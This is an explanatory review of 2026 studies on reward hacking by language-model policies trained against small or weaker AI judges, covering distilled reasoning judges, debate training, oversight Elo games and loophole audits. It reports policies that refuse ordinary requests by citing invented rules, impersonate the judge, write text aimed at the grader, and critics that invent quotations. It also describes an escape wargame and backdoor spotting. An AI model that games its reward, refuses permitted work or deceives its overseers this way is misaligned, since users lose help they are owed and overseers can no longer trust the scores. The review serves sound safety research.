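Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale ran the most direct test of whether reasoning protects a small judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* follows Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning the researchers could read and copy. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9.

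The team trained two kinds of judge on these scores, all from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The answer-only judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well as its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

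where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the gold judge's. Missing by three points gives a reward of 0.89, and an invalid output gives −1. This second stage mainly fixed the format. Before it, 5–10% of the outputs were unusable, for example because the judge never stopped writing, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

The team then used each judge to train three policies with GRPO: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The judges ranged from about a fifth to 3.5 times the size of the policy. To avoid ties, the team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so an answer with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 received 7.4. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

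By default, the team trained a policy on 32 GPUs and ran its reasoning judge on another 32, for about 120 hours.

Most policies trained against answer-only judges eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from their own judge. Their gold scores rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and led to a higher peak, as in Gao's experiments, but even the 14B judge, which was larger than every policy, did not prevent the fall. The team also tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge and the Llama policy, and none prevented it.

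Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly full marks from their own judge, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold score eventually fell, though less severely than with an answer-only judge of the same size.

By the usual standard of a gold-judge experiment, a 4B reasoning judge had succeeded where a 14B answer-only judge had failed.

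### What the highest-scoring policy had learned

The team then read more than 100 answers from the strongest policy, Llama 3.1 8B trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules and to add text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct, and it did this consistently in the answers the team read.

The gold judge gave these answers high scores even though its instructions already told it to look for answers written to manipulate it. The team rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this trick, but the gold judge still missed it.

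The trick also worked on the creative writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and ahead of Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome also depended on the starting model.

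Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8B reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. This judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the resulting 8B Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This policy had also learned to manipulate the judge, so its scores are not good evidence that it had caught up with some of the strongest models of 2025.

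### Which parts of the judge's training mattered

The team then changed the judges one feature at a time. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the gold judge, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B reasoning, with distillation | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, with distillation | 89.34 | Kept rising |
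| 4B reasoning, without distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, without distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 14B answer-only | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B answer-only, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict the gold scores of the policies trained with it. The 14B answer-only judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet its policies' gold scores collapsed. When the 4B judge learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without distillation, its agreement fell by less than one point, but its policies' gold scores also collapsed.

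*Rubrics* are written criteria for a particular prompt. The gold judge wrote them, and the 14B judge received them both during its training and when it scored the policy. They raised the agreement of an untrained 14B judge from 41.73 to 60.90, and of the trained one from 87.82 to 89.72, the highest in the table. Policy training with rubrics still ended in reward hacking. Having the gold judge's criteria was evidently not enough for the 14B judge to apply them to unusual answers as the gold judge did.

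The length of the reasoning also mattered. The team ran the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort and trained an 8B judge on the reasoning from each level.

| Reasoning effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Lengthening the judge's reasoning from 43 to 200 tokens added 6.1 points of agreement, and going from 200 to 982 added 3.4. The policies trained against the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking. Medium effort produced better gold scores than low effort, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average they were still below those from high effort. Shortening a judge's reasoning to save computation may therefore harm the trained policy more than one would expect from the drop in agreement.

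These results help explain why Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges usually trained worse policies than answer-only ones. Their gold judge gave only verdicts, so their reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to copy and learned through GRPO alone. Judges trained that way also failed in Meta's experiment.

These results are harder to reconcile with Mahan and colleagues' finding that copying GPT-4's critiques made a small judge worse. The base models may explain some of the difference, since Qwen3 could already produce long reasoning before its training as a judge. The tests also differed, since Meta's team measured how well a judge matched the teacher whose reasoning it had copied, while RewardBench measures whether a judge picks the better answer.

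### Errors inherited from the teacher

A distilled judge's error is the teacher's error plus the error made in copying the teacher. Training rewards the policy for finding answers that the judge scores much too high, whichever error is responsible. But a developer who checks the policy's answers with the teacher can detect only the copying error.

Suppose a useless answer deserves a score of 1, but the small judge gives it 9. If the teacher gives it 2, the gap of 7 shows the error. If the teacher also gives it 9, there is no gap, and the policy appears to have improved.

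Distilling the gold judge's reasoning probably had such a large effect because it kept the small judge closer to the gold judge on unfamiliar answers. An answer-only judge copies the gold judge's scores on familiar answers but may depart from them on unfamiliar ones, so the policy soon finds answers that fool only the small judge. When the small judge also copies the reasoning, the policy has to search for longer, and the answers it eventually finds fool both judges. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the long period of slow progress followed by a sudden rise.

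A high score from the teacher therefore doesn't show that a policy is good, particularly when the small judge closely copies it. In any gold-judge experiment, a smaller gap between the gold judge's score and the training judge's may mean that the training judge is harder to exploit, or that the policy has found an error both judges share.

A judge from another developer is a better check, but it can also fail. GPT-4.1 was fooled even though it had no part in training the policy. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have. The team did not report a test with such a model.

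It is also unclear when the policy stopped improving. The team's published example came from step 1,100, after the sudden rise, and no humans rated the earlier checkpoints. The slow gains of the first several hundred steps may have been real, in which case stopping before the rise would have left a useful policy. When both scores suddenly climb late in training, a developer should read the answers before continuing.

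## What happens when a policy is trained against a weaker judge

In Meta's experiment, policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters learned to exploit an answer-only judge with 14 billion, so a judge can fail even when it is larger than its policy. That leaves open whether a judge weaker than its policy fails sooner or more badly. How quickly a judge fails may depend on how skilled the policy is compared with the judge, or on the judge's own quality. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) calls these explanations the *gap account* and the *judge account*.

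Which account is right affects whether a developer can reuse a judge. If the gap account is right, a judge that was good enough for one policy may fail with a better one, or late in a run once the policy has overtaken it. If the judge account is right, the developer can measure the judge once and expect similar results with other policies.

### What each account predicts

Suppose that policies and judges take the same test, with these invented results.

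| Pairing | Problems the policy solves | Problems the judge solves | Policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| B | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| C | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| D | 90 | 80 | +10 |

The gap account predicts that A and C will do about equally well and that B and D will do worse. The judge account predicts that A will do about as well as B, and that C and D will do better because they share the better judge.

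Comparing B with C cannot show which account is right, because B should go worse under both accounts. Its judge is weaker in itself and also further behind the policy. Experimenters usually make this kind of comparison, keeping the policy and swapping the judge. To separate the accounts, they have to keep the judge and swap the policy, or find pairings where the judges differ but the policy's lead over the judge is similar.

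Earlier experiments that kept the same judge while varying the policy's size gave conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimised about as much as a smaller one, which supports the judge account. In Raychev and colleagues' runs against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked much earlier than the others, which supports the gap account. Wang also cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that more capable agents can exploit faulty rewards more, and that behaviour can change abruptly at certain levels of ability. A comparison of only two policy sizes could easily miss such a threshold.

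### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide the most explicit version of the idea behind the gap account. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, and the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

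The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the model's. An overseer with the same rating as the model wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

A player's rating in a game depends on its general ability, which the team measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. Below some level of ability, a player can't play the game at all. Above a higher level, more ability makes no difference. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw. The team assumed that the rating rises in a straight line between these levels, with one slope for overseers and another for the models they oversee.

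The team then had language models play four games against one another and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability. The team assumed that developers can work in stages, using each model they have checked to oversee a stronger one.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
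| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time.

These low figures seem to support the gap account, but the slopes they are based on support it less clearly. On the main debate dataset, stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge, while stronger judges decided correctly more often. The escaping AI's ability also made little difference in the escape simulation. This is closer to what the judge account predicts. Stronger models won more often at planting backdoors, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Overseers caught working backdoors about as often regardless of which model wrote them. Mafia was the only game in which more general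 ability clearly made a model better at deceiving.

Engels and colleagues also prompted their models to play rather than training them. A policy trained against one judge for hundreds of steps can discover ways to exploit it that nothing would lead a prompted model to try.

### Strong students of weak teachers

The case for optimism is that a strong model doesn't have to copy a weak teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports experiments in which GPT-4 learned language tasks from labels that a model at the level of GPT-2 had written. GPT-4 consistently did better than its teacher. The natural measure is the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

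$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and GPT-4 would reach 90% with true labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap, which was the typical result. When the researchers added a loss term that encouraged confident predictions, the student recovered nearly 80% of the gap, or nearly 84% accuracy in this example.

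In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) show theoretically that a student's improvement over its teacher is measured by its *misfit*, which is how far the student still departs from the teacher's labels after training on them. A student that reproduces the labels perfectly therefore gains nothing. With invented numbers, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error should be about 0.20.

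One reason to expect less from a weak judge in reinforcement learning is that the method worked particularly badly for reward modelling, where the strong model learns to judge answers from a weak model's preferences. None of the improvements came close to recovering the full gap there.

The other difference is that the student in these experiments learns from a fixed set of examples. If the teacher mislabels a tenth of them, that share stays the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the judge scores, so it can move towards answers the judge gets wrong. The student benefits from departing from the teacher, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the policy for agreeing with the judge.

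### A Gemini policy that overtakes its judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports the most direct test so far of training against a weaker judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model provides the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and less capable model, as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the policy's written solution, but not the policy's private reasoning or the correct answer. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that accepted it.

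The judge itself solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it, so the run began like pairing A in the table above and became like pairing B.

The team had the correct answers, which it used only to measure progress. To follow how well the judge told right from wrong, it used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

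$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c - p\,q}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $c$ is the share that are both correct and accepted. Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.61. If the policy still gets 70 answers right later in training, but the judge now accepts 69 of these and 24 of the wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93 while the MCC falls to 0.33.

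In the actual run, the reward rose and the MCC fell steadily. The policy's accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The peak was 77.3% when the true answers were used as the reward.

At its peak, the policy trained against the judge scored about six points higher than the judge itself, so it learned to solve more problems than the judge could before exploitation lowered its score. A developer who stopped training at that point would have had a useful policy. But tasks that need a judge have no answer key to show where the peak is.

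During training, the policy began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also skipped steps, adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

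Tricks that fool the judge may be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems, while the policy that learned from the judge lost less of its validation reward. They suggest that such tricks tend to work on any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

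The team then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The policy hacked this judge faster. According to the paper's summary, reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", but the experiment doesn't establish that. Cutting the judge's reasoning both made it worse and widened its gap with the policy, and the team didn't vary the policy's starting skill. Like the comparison of B with C, the result fits both accounts.

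In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and doubt that a better judge would be enough. They write that a policy trained alone learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried, and they suspect that strong optimisation would exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. On that view, the judge's quality and the gap between judge and policy can affect only how long the policy takes to exploit the judge.

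Two changes that might have helped the judge made the results worse. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. Making the policy write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster than before.

### Adding a critic to the training

*Debate* did help. In debate, a solver writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge reads both. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1 - r$. The same model plays both roles and learns from both, but after training the developer uses only the solver's first answer.

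Earlier researchers had trained models to debate, mostly to make the judge more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, after previous attempts had produced no significant gain. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver has to find its own answer, so the results can show whether debate makes a policy better at the task.

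With a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, only about two points above the 72.6% it reached without one. That recovers 45% of the gap between 72.6% and the 77.3% it reached with true answers. The larger benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, so a developer doesn't need to know when to stop training.

The evidence for the two points is weaker than it looks. The team pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and compared them with a single run on true answers. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

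The slower decline could also be a result of smaller updates to the solver, which would delay hacking even if the critic's arguments had no effect. Updates were probably smaller in the debate runs because the team cut the learning rate by three quarters for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

Debate helped most when the judge was weakened. A single critique slowed the hacking of this judge, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, although replies had brought no advantage with the ordinary judge. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the ordinary judge with one critique.

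### The critic also exploits the judge

The critic's reward comes from the same judge, so the critic can learn to exploit that judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, the solver gets no useful signal about which answers are right.

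The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training with current models normally leads to hacking by the critic. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limit, the critic did not behave as the team had hoped. It sometimes pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and wrote in bold and capital letters. In most runs, the prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did later, because confirming them lost reward.

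Training for reward also overrode instructions when the team told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver's peak accuracy returned to about the usual level, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. But prompting a model to give wrong answers induces only a mild form of misbehaviour, and the team did not test a model that had learned to mislead.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty doesn't matter much, because the developer throws the critic's text away. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, and say that a solution that survives such attacks is more likely to be sound. That is reasonable as long as a good attack is easier to make on a wrong answer than on a right one, but writing in capital letters works equally well against both.

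In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the solver improved even while the critic misled the judge. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of its two judges was a Llama model with 8 billion. The critic learned to denounce every solution harshly, and the Llama judge rejected more and more correct ones. The solver's accuracy kept rising, presumably because correct answers still earned slightly more than wrong ones. Methods such as GRPO respond to differences in reward between answers rather than to the overall level of reward.

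The solver also improved without a critic, but by less, so training against a weaker judge did not make the solver worse in these runs. But the results come from one random seed. The solver had also largely mastered the problems before training, and the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from learning to work within that limit.

### When a critic has something to offer

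*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that whether debate helps depends on the particular models. The study tested how well a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers as correct or wrong, but did not train a policy. The judge was tested first when the stronger model only argues for its answer, and then when a critic, played by the same model, also comments. The measure, macro-F1, weights performance on correct and wrong answers equally, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The first, fourth and fifth pairs in the table worked on programming problems, and the other two on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

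| Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

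The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero, and the first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Whether the critic was more accurate than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones predicted gains better than the gap in solving ability did. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no more accurate than the judge. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap in solving ability, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the Qwen judge gained.

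How the judge used the critique also mattered. Where debate helped, judges checked the critic's claims for themselves. The gpt-oss judge tended to summarise the critique instead. It had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it gave after reading one. These conditions are based on only five pairs, so they are a hypothesis to test on one's own models.

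In the three pairs that benefited, the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. One critique was enough, and further rounds of argument made no difference. The DeepMind team found replies useful with its weakened judge, but it measured the effect of training, in which a reply also changes which misleading claims the critic can make without being caught.

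Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on true answers to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. This is some evidence that the critic could provide useful information but that the judge was slow to respond to it.

### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

Wang designed an experiment to separate the two accounts, though with very small models. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After some fine-tuning on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each was given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on the judge's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the final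 answer was correct. Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty.

Wang measured a judge's quality by its *AUC* before training, which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Wang then set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, and followed the false-positive rate (FPR) through training. The *fooled fraction* is

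$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate at the start. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, $h$ is 0.37. At 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives the average between steps 101 and 150, which Wang uses as the depth of hacking.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Depth, 0.5B policy | Depth, 1.5B policy |
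|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | – | 0.702 | – | 0.980 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | – | 0.989 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.816 | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | – | 0.853 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.374 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | – | 0.673 | – |

Judges with higher AUC tended to be harder to exploit. Over the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the judge's lead over the policy was −0.30 (interval −0.80 to 0.34), so it could be zero.

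Wang also chose in advance two comparisons for which the accounts predict different results. In one, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B Qwen judge had over the 1.5B policy. On the gap account, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled. But the fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge, and the 3B judge eventually accepted far more wrong answers. The other comparison also went against the gap account.

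The rows with two policies are an even simpler test, because the judge stays the same. If the gap determined the depth, the 1.5B policy should have fooled each judge more deeply than the 0.5B policy did. But it fooled the 3B Qwen judge less deeply, and for the other three judges the depths differ by no more than 0.04.

Across model families, a judge's size alone was a poor predictor of how hard it was to fool. With the same policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). The judge from the policy's own family was the hardest to fool, though one might expect the opposite from Lu and colleagues' finding that judges accept more wrong answers when these resemble their own. Within each family, the larger judge did better.

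The answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake and no obvious tricks. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 such answers, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic error in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

Unlike the Gemini policy, these policies hardly improved before the judges began to fail. No pairing raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, and against the 1B OLMo judge the 0.5B policy fell from 33% to 2%. When rewarded using the true answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason it had improved so little. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with the true answers.

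Accuracy on the answers sampled during training did rise, but in the cases Wang checked, the policies had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer they already favoured. Some of the Gemini policy's early rise may also have come from greater consistency. If so, it learned less from its weaker judge than the six points suggest.

### Why the twelve pairings don't settle it

Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy, and it isn't a clean test of a weaker judge. The Qwen3 judge has 0.6 billion parameters and the policy has 1.5 billion, but the judge solved 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%, so it wasn't clearly weaker. It also belongs to a newer model family than the judges it would be compared with.

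The policy exploited this judge about as fast and as deeply as it did the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, so there is no sign that the smaller size did harm. But the depth was already 0.965 with the larger judge, which left almost no room for a worse result. Before the run, Wang had noted that this pairing could not show which account was right. The first choice had been a 0.5B judge from the policy's own family, but its AUC of 0.581 was below the minimum Wang had set.

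The statistics can't separate the accounts either, because the interval for the difference between the correlations of −0.69 and −0.30 extends to zero. This is partly because Wang calculates the judge's lead by subtracting the policy's accuracy from the judge's AUC. With only two policies, the lead and the AUC largely rise and fall together. The calculation also compares the judge's ability to recognise correct answers with the policy's ability to produce them, which are different skills.

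The design is also narrow in other ways. Each pairing had two to four runs, all on one set of easy problems, and the judges gave one-word answers without reasoning first. Larger judges that reason might behave differently, as they did in Meta's experiment. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking all the figures and reading the sampled answers.

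### Does a stronger policy reliably exploit a weaker judge?

Very few of these experiments trained a policy against a weaker judge. The Gemini judge became weaker than its policy soon after training began, and the version without reasoning was weaker still. The Llama judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment was weaker from the start. Elasky and colleagues used weaker judges in all five pairs but trained nothing, and Engels and colleagues did the same in their games. None of Wang's judges was clearly weaker than its policy.

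In the Gemini experiment, the policy exploited the judge every time it trained alone. In the other experiment, the solver's accuracy rose with or without a critic, and the critic did most of the exploiting. Both experiments used competition mathematics, but their results for the policy differ, so it is too strong to say that a policy reliably exploits a weaker judge. The next section also describes a judge with only 0.5 billion parameters that its policy did not exploit.

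A judge can also fail without being weaker than the policy. Wang's policies fooled judges up to sixteen times their size. Long optimisation against a frozen judge seems to be the more general danger, and it is still unclear how much a capability gap adds. One way to test this would be to train two policies against the same judge, one that starts well ahead of the judge and one that starts well behind it, then repeat the experiment with a better judge.

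The evidence so far tends to support the judge account, mainly because changing the policy while keeping the same judge has had small or inconsistent effects. On either account, a more accurate judge should resist exploitation for longer, because improving the judge also narrows its gap with the policy. The disagreement matters to a developer only when they keep an old judge for a much stronger policy, and nobody has yet tested that case directly with large models.

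## Auditing and protecting a small judge

Whichever account is right, a developer can test a judge before reinforcement learning begins, but the test has to include the policy that the judge will train. A benchmark measures how often the judge errs on other models' answers, while the policy can exploit only the errors the judge makes on the policy's own answers.

### Which error the policy finds first

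Under GRPO, a policy learns a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick by chance and the judge then rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction by multiplying two rates that a developer can measure in advance:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the share of them that follow a worthless pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded errors per step. The team predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

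To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges, from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, each compared the policy's answers with the correct ones. The team looked for 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematics, such as stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct and text addressed to the grader. They measured each judge's false-positive rate by submitting an example of each kind as the answer to 471 problems. To estimate how often the policy produced such answers, they sampled 4,000 of its answers, about 5% of what one training run generates.

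The table shows two of their runs against the same 1.5B judge. The policy wrote 256 answers per step.

| Run | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Rewarded errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| First | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Second | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Second | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

For pattern A, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 gives 3.3 rewarded errors per step. In the first run, the policy exploited A first, although the judge accepted B more often. In the second, it exploited B first, although it had been writing C more often. A developer who had measured only how often the judge accepted each pattern, or only how often the policy wrote it, would have guessed the wrong pattern in one of the two runs.

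The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure correctly identified the first pattern exploited in all 12, compared with 6 for the false-positive rate alone and 2 for the policy's rate alone. These 12 results aren't independent, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. But exposure was also correct in six later runs, each with a different starting policy, including the two in the table.

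Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling it about halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold within 300 steps, but 1.9 isn't a safe limit for longer training. If the team's fitted curve holds beyond 300 steps, a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would take hold after about 570 steps.

### What the audit can and cannot predict

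Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, and in the main runs they replaced about a quarter of those with worthless answers. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The three matching runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The experiment therefore shows which known flaw a policy will find first once it writes the pattern often enough, but not how often ordinary policies reach that point.

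In the six later runs, the team planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. That is closer to what could happen by accident when a developer fine-tunes a policy on text from other models. The team cites Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who found that a share of about 1% is enough for the behaviour to resurface in reinforcement learning.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. None happened on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the signal

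$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The signal is 1.9 with 20% accepted, as on the hard problems, and 0.7 with 64% accepted, as on the easy ones. A worthless answer that gets through on a hard problem counts for far more because it may be the only one the judge rewards. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, which may have contributed. A developer should still audit on the hardest prompts in the training set.

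For a pattern to spread, the judge also has to accept it more often than the policy's average answer. In one run, the judge accepted 30% of the answers with a particular pattern and 26% of all the policy's answers, but the pattern never spread despite this small advantage.

Blocking a known trick helps little by itself. In two runs, the team added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A larger policy may also find patterns outside the 14 kinds, so passing an audit does not show that a judge is safe.

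### Accurate judges that a policy can still fool

In six runs with planted patterns, the policy never exploited the smallest judge, xVerify, which has 0.5 billion parameters, a third of the policy's size. In the audit, xVerify accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of the problems. Its size clearly doesn't explain this resistance, because a Qwen3.6 judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one of the patterns on 85% of the problems, while a Qwen3.8 judge with 27 billion accepted none on more than 1.5%.

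Having the correct answer wasn't enough either, because all seven judges had it. Access to the answer does make a small judge feasible, since comparing two short answers takes much less skill than solving the problem. xVerify was also trained specifically for such comparisons, and it gives only a verdict, without reasoning.

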